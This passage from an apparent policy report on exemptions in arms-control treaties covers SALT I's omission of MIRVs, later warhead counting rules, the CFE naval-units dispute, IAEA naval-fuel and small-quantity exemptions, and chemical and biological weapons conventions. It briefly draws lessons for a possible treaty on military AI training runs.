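The talks produced a treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). The agreement barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972, but let them finish those already under construction. The United States had 1,054 fixed ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618. The United States could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, provided that each dismantled an older launcher for every one it added.

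Besides warheads, the agreement left out bombers, cruise missiles and ICBMs on mobile launchers. American negotiators wanted to ban mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify. Soviet negotiators replied that neither country had any, so a freeze should not apply to them. Six days before the signing, the American delegation dropped its demand "in the interest of concluding the Interim Agreement" and left the question for the next talks. It added that the United States would consider any deployment in the meantime inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

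Both countries could also replace old missiles with better ones if they increased a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15%. This allowed a large increase in volume, because a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has about 1.52 (1.15³) times the volume. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, President Gerald Ford's advisers say Soviet engineers took about a year to rebuild an old silo for a new missile, the SS-19. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said the rebuilt silos might be more than 15% bigger in volume. The SS-19 could carry six warheads.

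### Why the negotiators left out multiple warheads

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads that travel on one missile and strike separate targets. They make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker would have to fire all its missiles to attack half of the enemy's silos. If each carries ten, 200 missiles are enough to attack all 1,000 silos, so both countries have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

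The American lead was probably the main reason for leaving MIRVs out. The United States first tested them in August 1968, about five years before the Soviet Union. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) uses American records to show that President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American nuclear superiority. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, proposed banning both MIRVs and ABM systems and ending launcher construction, but Nixon did not let him present the proposal to the Soviet side. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement's five-year term, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

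A MIRV ban was difficult to verify, but how difficult depended on timing. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell whether it had one warhead or several. A ban was therefore easiest to check before either country had finished testing, and the United States finished in the summer of 1970.

In April 1970 the American delegation proposed a MIRV ban that would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation proposed to prohibit production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. The American terms would have let the United States keep producing a design it had largely tested, while the Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union use tests to catch up. Kieninger concludes that the White House demanded inspections because it knew Moscow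 would refuse them. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), the American conditions also included inspecting Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and dismantling early-warning radars.

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, also doubts that verification decided the matter. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), he points out that Nixon's advisory committee thought the United States could monitor a test ban without inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and they objected to a testing moratorium because it would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary.

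The wish for a quick agreement also played some part. When the head of the Soviet delegation raised a complete ABM ban in July 1971, Nixon told Smith that he did not want to return to "the realm of comprehensive agreements". But haste explains why the agreement left out mobile launchers better than it explains why MIRVs were left out. The talks lasted two and a half years, long enough to negotiate about MIRVs if both governments had wanted to.

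A serious American offer to ban MIRVs might not have succeeded. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs in the first round of talks. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban them the key decision of SALT I, but he doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow.

### Launchers and warheads in the 1970s

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force, according to Kieninger. The table compares the missile forces of 1972 with those the two governments declared in June 1979, when they signed the next agreement.

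| | United States, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1972 | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 | 656 | 950 |
| All launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 | 1,710 | 2,348 |
| Missile warheads, roughly | 5,900 | 3,700 | 7,000 | 5,000 to 6,000 |

The launcher totals hardly changed between 1972 and 1979. The warhead figures are much less exact. Those for 1972 come from a letter defending SALT I that Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig's American figure was for the force that SALT I permitted, and the United States was still installing many of those warheads. His Soviet figure is well above the number of Soviet launchers, although the Soviet Union had no MIRVs yet, so he may have included other kinds of warhead. The 1979 figures are also approximate,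 but they leave little doubt that the number of Soviet warheads grew substantially while the number of launchers stayed level.

Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully. The American arms control agency had warned in 1969 that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978, so that 400 missiles would carry 3,200 warheads. Kissinger himself had set out the consequences in a memo to Nixon in July 1970.

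### How later agreements counted them

By 1973 the United States wanted limits on Soviet MIRVs, but it had little left to trade. Kissinger asked Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have let only the United States deploy them. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". He also considered letting the Soviet Union keep more launchers in return for an American advantage in missiles with MIRVs. According to a Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, Schlesinger dismissed that idea because American missiles lacked the accuracy and lifting power to make such an advantage useful.

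Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. This brought bombers under a limit for the first time. The 1,320 limit was too high to require any cuts. Even in 1979, the United States had only 1,046 such launchers and the Soviet Union 752. The two governments still disagreed about American cruise missiles and the Backfire, a bomber that the Soviet Union did not consider strategic.

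They also had to decide how to count missiles without seeing their warheads. A draft text of November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the verification of MIRVs as unresolved. SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, solved the problem with a *type rule*. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, and so did every launcher built for it. Some Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 missiles carried single warheads but still counted toward the MIRV limit because the Soviet Union had tested other versions with several. The rule could overstate the number of missiles with MIRVs, but each country could apply it by watching the other's tests.

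SALT II kept the Vladivostok limits of 2,400 and 1,320 and counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles toward the 1,320. It also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, with a maximum of ten on any new ICBM. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway, but the United States abandoned that commitment in 1986.

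The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991 (START I) finally limited warheads. Each side could have up to 6,000, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles, and up to 1,600 missiles and bombers to carry them. The treaty assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could open the front section of a few missiles each year to check that they carried no more.

The rules deliberately undercounted the weapons on bombers. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. An American bomber with such missiles normally counted as 10 warheads, though it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one as 8, though it could carry up to 16. A hypothetical fleet of 100 American bombers with 20 cruise missiles each and 50 with 16 bombs each would carry 2,800 weapons but count as only 1,050. Negotiators accepted this because bombers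 take hours to reach their targets and are less suited to a surprise attack than missiles. The undercounting encouraged both countries to rely more on bombers, as the negotiators wanted.

### What New START still left out

New START, signed in 2010, replaced START I, which had expired in 2009. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate than assigning a number to each missile type. It continued to undercount the weapons on bombers, counting each bomber as one warhead.

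| | SALT I | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on missiles | No limit | Limits by missile type | 4,900 | Within a total of 1,550 |
| Bombers | Left out | Within the total of 2,400 | Counted at a discount | One warhead each |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

New START did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, which armies might use on a battlefield. American officials have estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads and the United States about 200. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it asked the president to seek talks on these weapons within a year of the treaty's entry into force, but no agreement followed. Short-range weapons have stayed outside all of these treaties for more than fifty years, partly because the country with more of them would have to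 give up more.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. An American compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without an official American reply.

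For the first time in decades, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Trump has called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty and said he wants China to join. Russia said on 11 February that it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf (2026) for Fox News. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on a successor that month, but Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking. The November declaration attributed to Trump, Xi and Putin set no new limits.

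### The Soviet divisions that joined the navy

The 1990 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE) covered more of the weapons in its field from the start. Its 22 parties belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

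Article III of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) counted all equipment of the types it limited in the treaty area, with a few listed exceptions. These included museum pieces, equipment awaiting export, and armoured vehicles held by internal security forces. None mentioned naval units, but the Soviet Union argued for a further exception on the grounds that naval forces as such were outside the negotiations.

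Before the treaty took effect, the Soviet military transferred three army divisions to coastal defence and naval infantry (soldiers who serve with the navy), then claimed that their equipment did not count. When the parties exchanged data at the signing in November 1990, the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items of equipment. It corrected some figures by February 1991 but still omitted almost 5,500 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. Of these, 3,738 belonged to coastal defence and naval infantry, including 933 tanks. Another 1,701 were armoured vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which guard and operate nuclear missiles. The rest belonged to civil defence.

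The tanks were about 7% of the 13,150 that the Soviet Union could keep in the area, so the transfer alone did not threaten the balance in Europe. The precedent was more worrying, because if a tank stopped counting when its unit joined the navy, the Soviet Union could transfer other divisions to it too.

The Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, suggested that a future treaty on naval forces might cover the equipment. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body", according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading of Article III, and in February 1991 the American government announced that it would not send the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union complied. In March the Soviet Union offered to count half of the disputed weapons,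 but the United States wanted more. In May President Mikhail Gorbachev sent the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* reports that Moiseyev had orders not to come home without a solution.

The Soviet Union settled the dispute with a legally binding statement in Vienna on 14 June 1991, which the other 21 states accepted in statements of their own. Neither side had to give up its reading of Article III. Under the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the naval units could keep their equipment, but only up to the amount they had in November 1990. The Soviet Union would hold correspondingly fewer weapons elsewhere in the area to keep its total, including the naval units' equipment, within the treaty's limits.

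To make up the difference, the Soviet Union promised to remove another 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery from the totals. It could destroy or convert half of the tanks inside the treaty's area and the other half outside it. American lawyers noticed that half of 933 was 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up to 467 inside the area. For 753 of the armoured vehicles, workers only had to replace the seats on one side with ammunition racks, and the vehicles would no longer count as troop carriers.

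The Strategic Rocket Forces kept an exemption for their 1,701 vehicles. The Soviet Union could not increase that number or give those forces tanks or artillery. The United States accepted this partly because it worried about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became less stable. Other parties could ask to inspect the naval units. The statement also applied the limits to all land-based equipment of the types the treaty covered, "irrespective of assignment", unless a text expressly exempted it. This included the civil defence equipment and made further transfers pointless.

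The treaty had a much larger gap east of the Urals, where its limits did not apply. Between 1988 and the signing, the Soviet Union transferred about 77,000 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles out of its forces in the treaty area, some 20 times as many items as the naval units held. Much of this equipment went east of the Urals. In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 items there by the end of 1995, but the pledge was only politically binding. Because the other states had agreed to the boundary, they had a much weaker legal case against moving weapons across it than against relabelling weapons inside it.

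### Did the omissions redirect the arms race?

Smith warned Nixon in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The growth in warheads after 1972 fits his prediction. Because the agreement froze launchers, each country could enlarge its missile force mainly by fitting more warheads. Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States was ahead.

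But the MIRV programme predated SALT I. President Lyndon Johnson had approved it in January 1965, and the United States had finished testing nearly two years before the agreement. One purpose of MIRVs was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, yet the programme continued after the ABM Treaty restricted those defences. MIRVs were also a cheap way to respond to the growing Soviet missile force. Without SALT I, both countries would probably still have deployed them, and the Soviet Union could have put them on a larger force. Krepon says it was producing 200 to 300 missiles a year during the talks. A freeze on launchers becomes more valuable when each one can hold six or ten warheads. Kieninger argues that SALT I spurred the arms race, but his evidence shows more clearly that it failed to stop a race already under way.

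SALT I also provided tools that later agreements used. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them, and a joint commission handled questions about compliance. The SALT II type rule would have been hard to apply without such promises. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit the later treaties with helping to achieve dramatic cuts in both arsenals since the Cold War. Relations between the two governments mattered at least as much as the treaties. SALT II set detailed limits in 1979, but the large cuts came only after Gorbachev took power and the Cold War began to end.

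But deferral had a lasting drawback. John McCloy, who chaired Nixon's advisory committee, warned in 1970 that a MIRV ban might not be negotiable later if the parties left it out of the main agreement. He was largely right. In 1974 the two countries could agree only on a ceiling above what either had deployed. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. The early limits seem to have made warheads easier to count later, but years of deployment made them much harder to get rid of.

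The conventional forces dispute ended better because the other states refused to defer it. They had an inventory of the equipment and a general counting rule, and they could decline to ratify a treaty that the Soviet government wanted. Settling the dispute took seven months, compared with the 22 years between SALT I and the entry into force of START I's warhead limits.

A treaty that capped civilian training runs and left military ones to a later protocol would probably have more in common with SALT I. Armies could train above the cap while the talks went on, and whichever country was ahead would have a reason to prolong them. The best time to include military runs is therefore before any army has trained a model that its government would refuse to give up, just as the best time to ban MIRVs was before the tests were complete. Waiting could do even more harm with AI, because inspectors can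 watch a government destroy a missile, but it is much harder to prove that an army has deleted every copy of a model. If negotiators can't get an immediate limit, they should at least try to freeze military runs at their current size during the talks. The freeze should be in the treaty itself, because the 1972 American statement on mobile missiles did not bind the Soviet Union.

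## Exemptions by purpose and small quantity: nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station as well as a bomb, and laboratories that design gas masks need real nerve agent to test them. Treaties that control such materials therefore exempt certain purposes, amounts too small to make a weapon, or both.

### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". It also accepts safeguards, the records and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to a bomb. But the treaty requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, so it neither bans a military submarine's reactor nor requires safeguards on it. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, traces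 this limit mainly to Italy and Germany. He writes in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) that they intervened on the point during the treaty negotiations and later helped to put a matching clause into the agency's model safeguards agreement.

That clause is paragraph 14 of the model, INFCIRC/153, and it appears as Article 14 in many countries' own agreements. It lets a state take material out of safeguards for a "non-proscribed military activity". The IAEA text sets these conditions:

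- The state must tell the agency about the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into a nuclear explosive while it is outside safeguards.
- The state and the agency must make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.
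- The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
- The agency must agree to the arrangement, but only to matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

The state therefore has to declare the exempt material, but the clause sets no limit on the amount and gives inspectors no right to see it while it is in use. The agency can't reject a submarine programme, but it can influence the terms of the arrangement that the exemption requires.

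The clause also does not define where the military activity begins and ends. Uranium passes through enrichment plants, fuel factories and stores before it reaches a submarine's reactor, and it returns to storage afterwards. If the exemption covered all these stages, inspectors would be unable to track the material where it is easiest to divert. If it covered only the fuel's time in the submarine, they could check the fuel before it went in and after it came out.

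### The Australian, Brazilian and South Korean arrangements

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model agreement in 1971, but according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*, no country has yet concluded an Article 14 arrangement. Three countries are now negotiating one or its equivalent.

| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
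| Fuel | Highly enriched uranium in sealed units from the United States or Britain | Low-enriched uranium, made into fuel in Brazil | Imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, made into fuel in South Korea |
| Rule | Article 14: safeguards not applied | Article 13: special procedures | Article 14: safeguards not applied |
| Technical talks began | May 2023 | May 2022 | October 2026 |
| First submarine expected | Early 2030s | 2038 | Mid-2030s |

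Australia is acquiring eight submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United States and Britain. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy, Vienna, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Australia was still in talks with the agency about the design of the future arrangement and how to divide up the new facilities for accounting purposes. Inspectors have meanwhile visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples under Australia's existing agreements. A treaty between the three governments forbids any transfer of fuel until the arrangement is in place, so Australia could not lawfully receive the submarines' reactors if the talks failed.

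Brazil's programme comes under a separate agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency. Article 13 mentions submarines by name and provides for "special procedures" while they use the material, which suggests that some checks will continue. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that inspectors have begun checking the design of a prototype reactor on land, using a procedure that protects sensitive information. Brazil's statement to an NPT conference in May 2026 (Brazil, 2026) described the consultations as regular but announced no agreement. Brazil fears that inspections could reveal sensitive details, according to an interview with the admiral in charge in Correio Braziliense, *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear* (2026). An agreement is not very urgent, since the navy now expects the submarine in 2038, 13 years late (Petrov,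 *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, 2026).

When an arrangement is ready, the agency's director general will send it to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board must approve it.

### The objections to paragraph 14

*Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) calls the clause a loophole. Rauf expects the three programmes to put several thousand kilograms of uranium outside safeguards, some of it weapons-grade. The IAEA treats 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so a tonne would be enough for 40. Inspectors would also lose their unbroken record of where the material is (known as "continuity of knowledge"), and other countries could cite the exemption as a precedent.

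The AUKUS governments reject the word "loophole". They argue in *Nuclear safeguards and the NPT* (Australian Embassy, Vienna, 2025) that the drafters foresaw naval reactors and wrote the clause for them. Australia will receive its fuel only inside complete, welded power units that never need refuelling. Removing the fuel would be complicated and highly visible, and would disable the submarine. Turning the fuel into a bomb would then require chemical processing plants that Australia doesn't have and has promised not to seek, and inspectors can check that none exist.

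This is a good answer to the fear that Australia will divert its fuel, although Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse the promises. It is a weaker answer to the worry about precedent, because the protection comes from the sealed units, not from paragraph 14. South Korea and Brazil will make their own fuel from low-enriched uranium. It can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but it will pass through domestic factories before it reaches a submarine, so those factories need close inspection.

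The other dispute is about who should set the terms. Opponents of AUKUS asked for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement, according to Noah Mayhew's commentary for the European Leadership Network. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China made a similar argument about South Korea on 18 November 2026. China's ambassador wanted the Board and all member states to decide how to monitor the fuel, while the United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate. In the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, the AUKUS governments call China's campaign politically motivated and defend every member's right to negotiate in confidence.

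China has an obvious military interest in stopping the submarines, but its procedural complaint has some merit. The first arrangement will influence later ones, even though Australia says it does not want to impose a model on anyone. Most of the states affected will have had no part in writing that first arrangement.

### The small quantities protocol

Paragraph 37 of the model agreement exempts material by amount. At a state's request, the agency must exempt up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, along with 10 tonnes of natural uranium and some other materials. Enriched uranium counts according to its enrichment. If w is the weight and e is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, the amount counted is

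w × e, if e is 20% or more

w × 5e², if e is below 20%

A state could therefore exempt about 1.08 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, 5 kg at 20%, or 80 kg at the 5% typical of power reactor fuel, none of which is close to enough for a bomb.

The limit for natural uranium is much looser. About 0.711% of natural uranium is uranium-235. If an enrichment plant left 0.3% in its waste, 10 tonnes would yield

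10,000 kg × (0.00711 − 0.003) ÷ (0.93 − 0.003) ≈ 44 kg

of uranium enriched to 93%, more than the agency's figure for one bomb. The exemption is tolerable only because the state would also need an enrichment plant, which it would have to declare.

In the early 1970s the IAEA used these limits as the basis of a much wider exemption, the small quantities protocol. A state qualified if its material stayed below the limits and none of it was in a *facility*, such as a reactor or a fuel factory. The protocol suspended most of the detailed rules in the state's safeguards agreement. The state did not have to give the agency an initial inventory, and inspectors had no right to make routine visits. If the state built a reactor, it did not have to supply the design until six months before bringing in nuclear material.

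The protocol saved a lot of pointless work, because most of the states that signed had little or no nuclear material. But it also suspended the inspections that could have shown whether a state qualified, so the agency had to accept a government's word that it was below the limits. A government with a secret programme would have given the same assurance.

In September 2005, the IAEA Board of Governors decided that the small quantities protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and adopted a revised version. A state that has a nuclear facility, or plans to build one, no longer qualifies. States with the revised protocol must report all the nuclear material they hold and tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility, and inspectors can visit. The revision restored these checks without changing the quantity limits.

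However, the revised text bound only the states that agreed to it. The Board had approved the old version for Saudi Arabia in June 2005, three months before the change, even though the United States, the European Union and Australia had asked the kingdom to accept inspections anyway. The Saudi agreement entered into force in 2009. The kingdom later began building a small research reactor in Riyadh, and in 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said it would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did. The old protocol limited what inspectors could ask to see throughout this period.

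There is no public evidence that Saudi Arabia used the protocol to hide a weapons programme. It could not have kept the protocol after loading fuel into the reactor, and in 2024 it asked the agency to cancel the protocol from the end of that year. But the gap for this one country stayed open for 19 years after the Board identified the problem. About twenty other states, most with no known significant nuclear activity, still had the old version in the mid-2020s.

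### India's peaceful explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a plutonium device underground in the Rajasthan desert and described it as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement limiting it to peaceful purposes. The United States had sold India heavy water for the reactor on similar terms. Neither agreement mentioned explosions, and India had not joined the NPT, so it had not promised to avoid "other nuclear explosive devices".

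Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had warned in 1971 that his government would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach of the agreement. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret it for a hypothetical case. India could also cite the American and Soviet programmes of peaceful explosions.

An inspector at the crater with perfect instruments could have measured the yield of India's explosion but could not have determined its purpose. A plutonium device used to break up rock releases the same energy and shakes the ground in the same way as a bomb test, and its designers learn the same things from it. Raja Ramanna, who directed the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and India openly tested weapons the following year.

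Submarine fuel is different because a state that wanted to use it for a weapon would have to take it out of the reactor, process it and build a bomb, and inspectors would have a chance to notice each step. India didn't need to take any such steps, because its exempt activity was already the one that Canada wanted to prevent.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries began meeting to agree on stricter conditions for their sales. This forum is now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union solved the same problem between themselves by classifying explosions by place instead of purpose. The NPT had already solved it for its non-nuclear parties by prohibiting every nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose.

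### What the Chemical Weapons Convention permits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, could not use so simple a rule. Factories use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics, and thiodiglycol, a raw material for mustard gas, to make ink. Article II therefore defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them, except those meant for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". It permits four groups of purposes:

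- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Intention still matters legally, but the condition about types and quantities lets inspectors compare a company's stock with the business that supposedly needs it. A company with 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol has a plausible explanation if its customers are ink makers, but not if it has no customers and a contract with an artillery depot.

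The convention also sets numerical thresholds, which depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry uses it. It lists chemicals in three schedules. The figures below are annual amounts at one site or plant.

| | Example | Owner must declare | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX | Above 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protection | All declared production sites |
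| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

(A few Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds.)

Schedule 1 contains the chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons. A party may have them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and may not hold more than 1 tonne at any time or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. It may make them at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel can hold more than 100 litres and the larger vessels together can hold no more than 500 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and approved laboratories may make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. All of these amounts count toward the 1-tonne limits.

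The limits on equipment are useful because a large chemical plant is harder to hide than the amount of nerve agent a government made last year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, inspects these sites and can install instruments there. A party may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party, which may not pass them on. Both must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before the transfer.

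One tonne is very little for an army. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the convention. But one tonne would be an enormous amount for terrorists. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a few litres of impure sarin. The limit prevents a military arsenal, but protecting the permitted stock from thieves depends on guards and locks.

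The known violations have mostly happened outside the permitted stocks. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined in 2013. Britain accuses Russia of secretly making small amounts of novichok, the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018. Russia denies this. Novichok agents were not on any schedule then, so the rules on declaring Schedule 1 chemicals did not cover them. They were still illegal as weapons because the general definition, which is based on purpose, covers every toxic chemical, but that definition did not help inspectors know where to look. The parties added novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2020.

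A party that suspects a hidden site can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though none has ever done so. Inspectors would have managed access, like that proposed for secret computing sites.

### Chemicals for police

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use in war. It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unscheduled chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Parties must declare which of these agents they hold, but not the quantities.

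In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the building before storming it, and around 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas and the lack of prompt medical care. British scientists later found traces of two powerful opioids, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing and in a urine sample. These drugs act on the central nervous system, and their effects do not reliably wear off once exposure ends.

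Governments disagreed on whether the convention allowed this. The permitted purpose is law enforcement "including" riot control, which on a plain reading covers other police methods too. A government facing armed hostage-takers may also have no good alternative. But gas spreads unevenly, and a dose that knocks out an armed man near the vent may kill a child beside him. The exemption could also weaken the convention, because an army could develop and stockpile new agents, and the means of spreading them, while claiming they were for police use. It would not have to declare them if they were neither listed in the convention's schedules nor riot control agents.

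In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, the parties voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using such drugs in aerosol form is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia voted against. The decision narrows the exemption without amending the treaty. It does not cover other means of delivery, such as darts, and has no inspection procedure of its own. A state that rejects the majority's interpretation can also continue to apply its own.

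### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses a similar test but with far less detail and enforcement. Parties may not have biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The text gives no numbers. One gram of anthrax might be too much for a hospital but reasonable for a vaccine laboratory. The convention has no inspectorate. A party can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

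Since 1987 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports on their high-security laboratories and defence research. The reports are not legally required, and many states have never sent one. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose biodefence and company secrets without catching violators. The objection about catching violators is more serious for biological weapons than for nerve agents, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a small sample in days and then destroy it.

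The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines, did much of the work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and inspectors had no right to check that explanation.

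Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that seemed unsuited to vaccine work, including a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts said the research was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the offensive programme in 1992. An agreement with Britain and the United States to open more sites broke down before foreign experts reached the main military laboratories.

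This programme was illegal despite the exemption, because tonnes of weaponised anthrax have no protective justification. But the exemption gave it a cover story, since a real vaccine institute also has fermenters, dangerous strains and a plausible reason for secrecy. Without access to records and stocks, foreigners could not tell a weapons facility from a vaccine institute.

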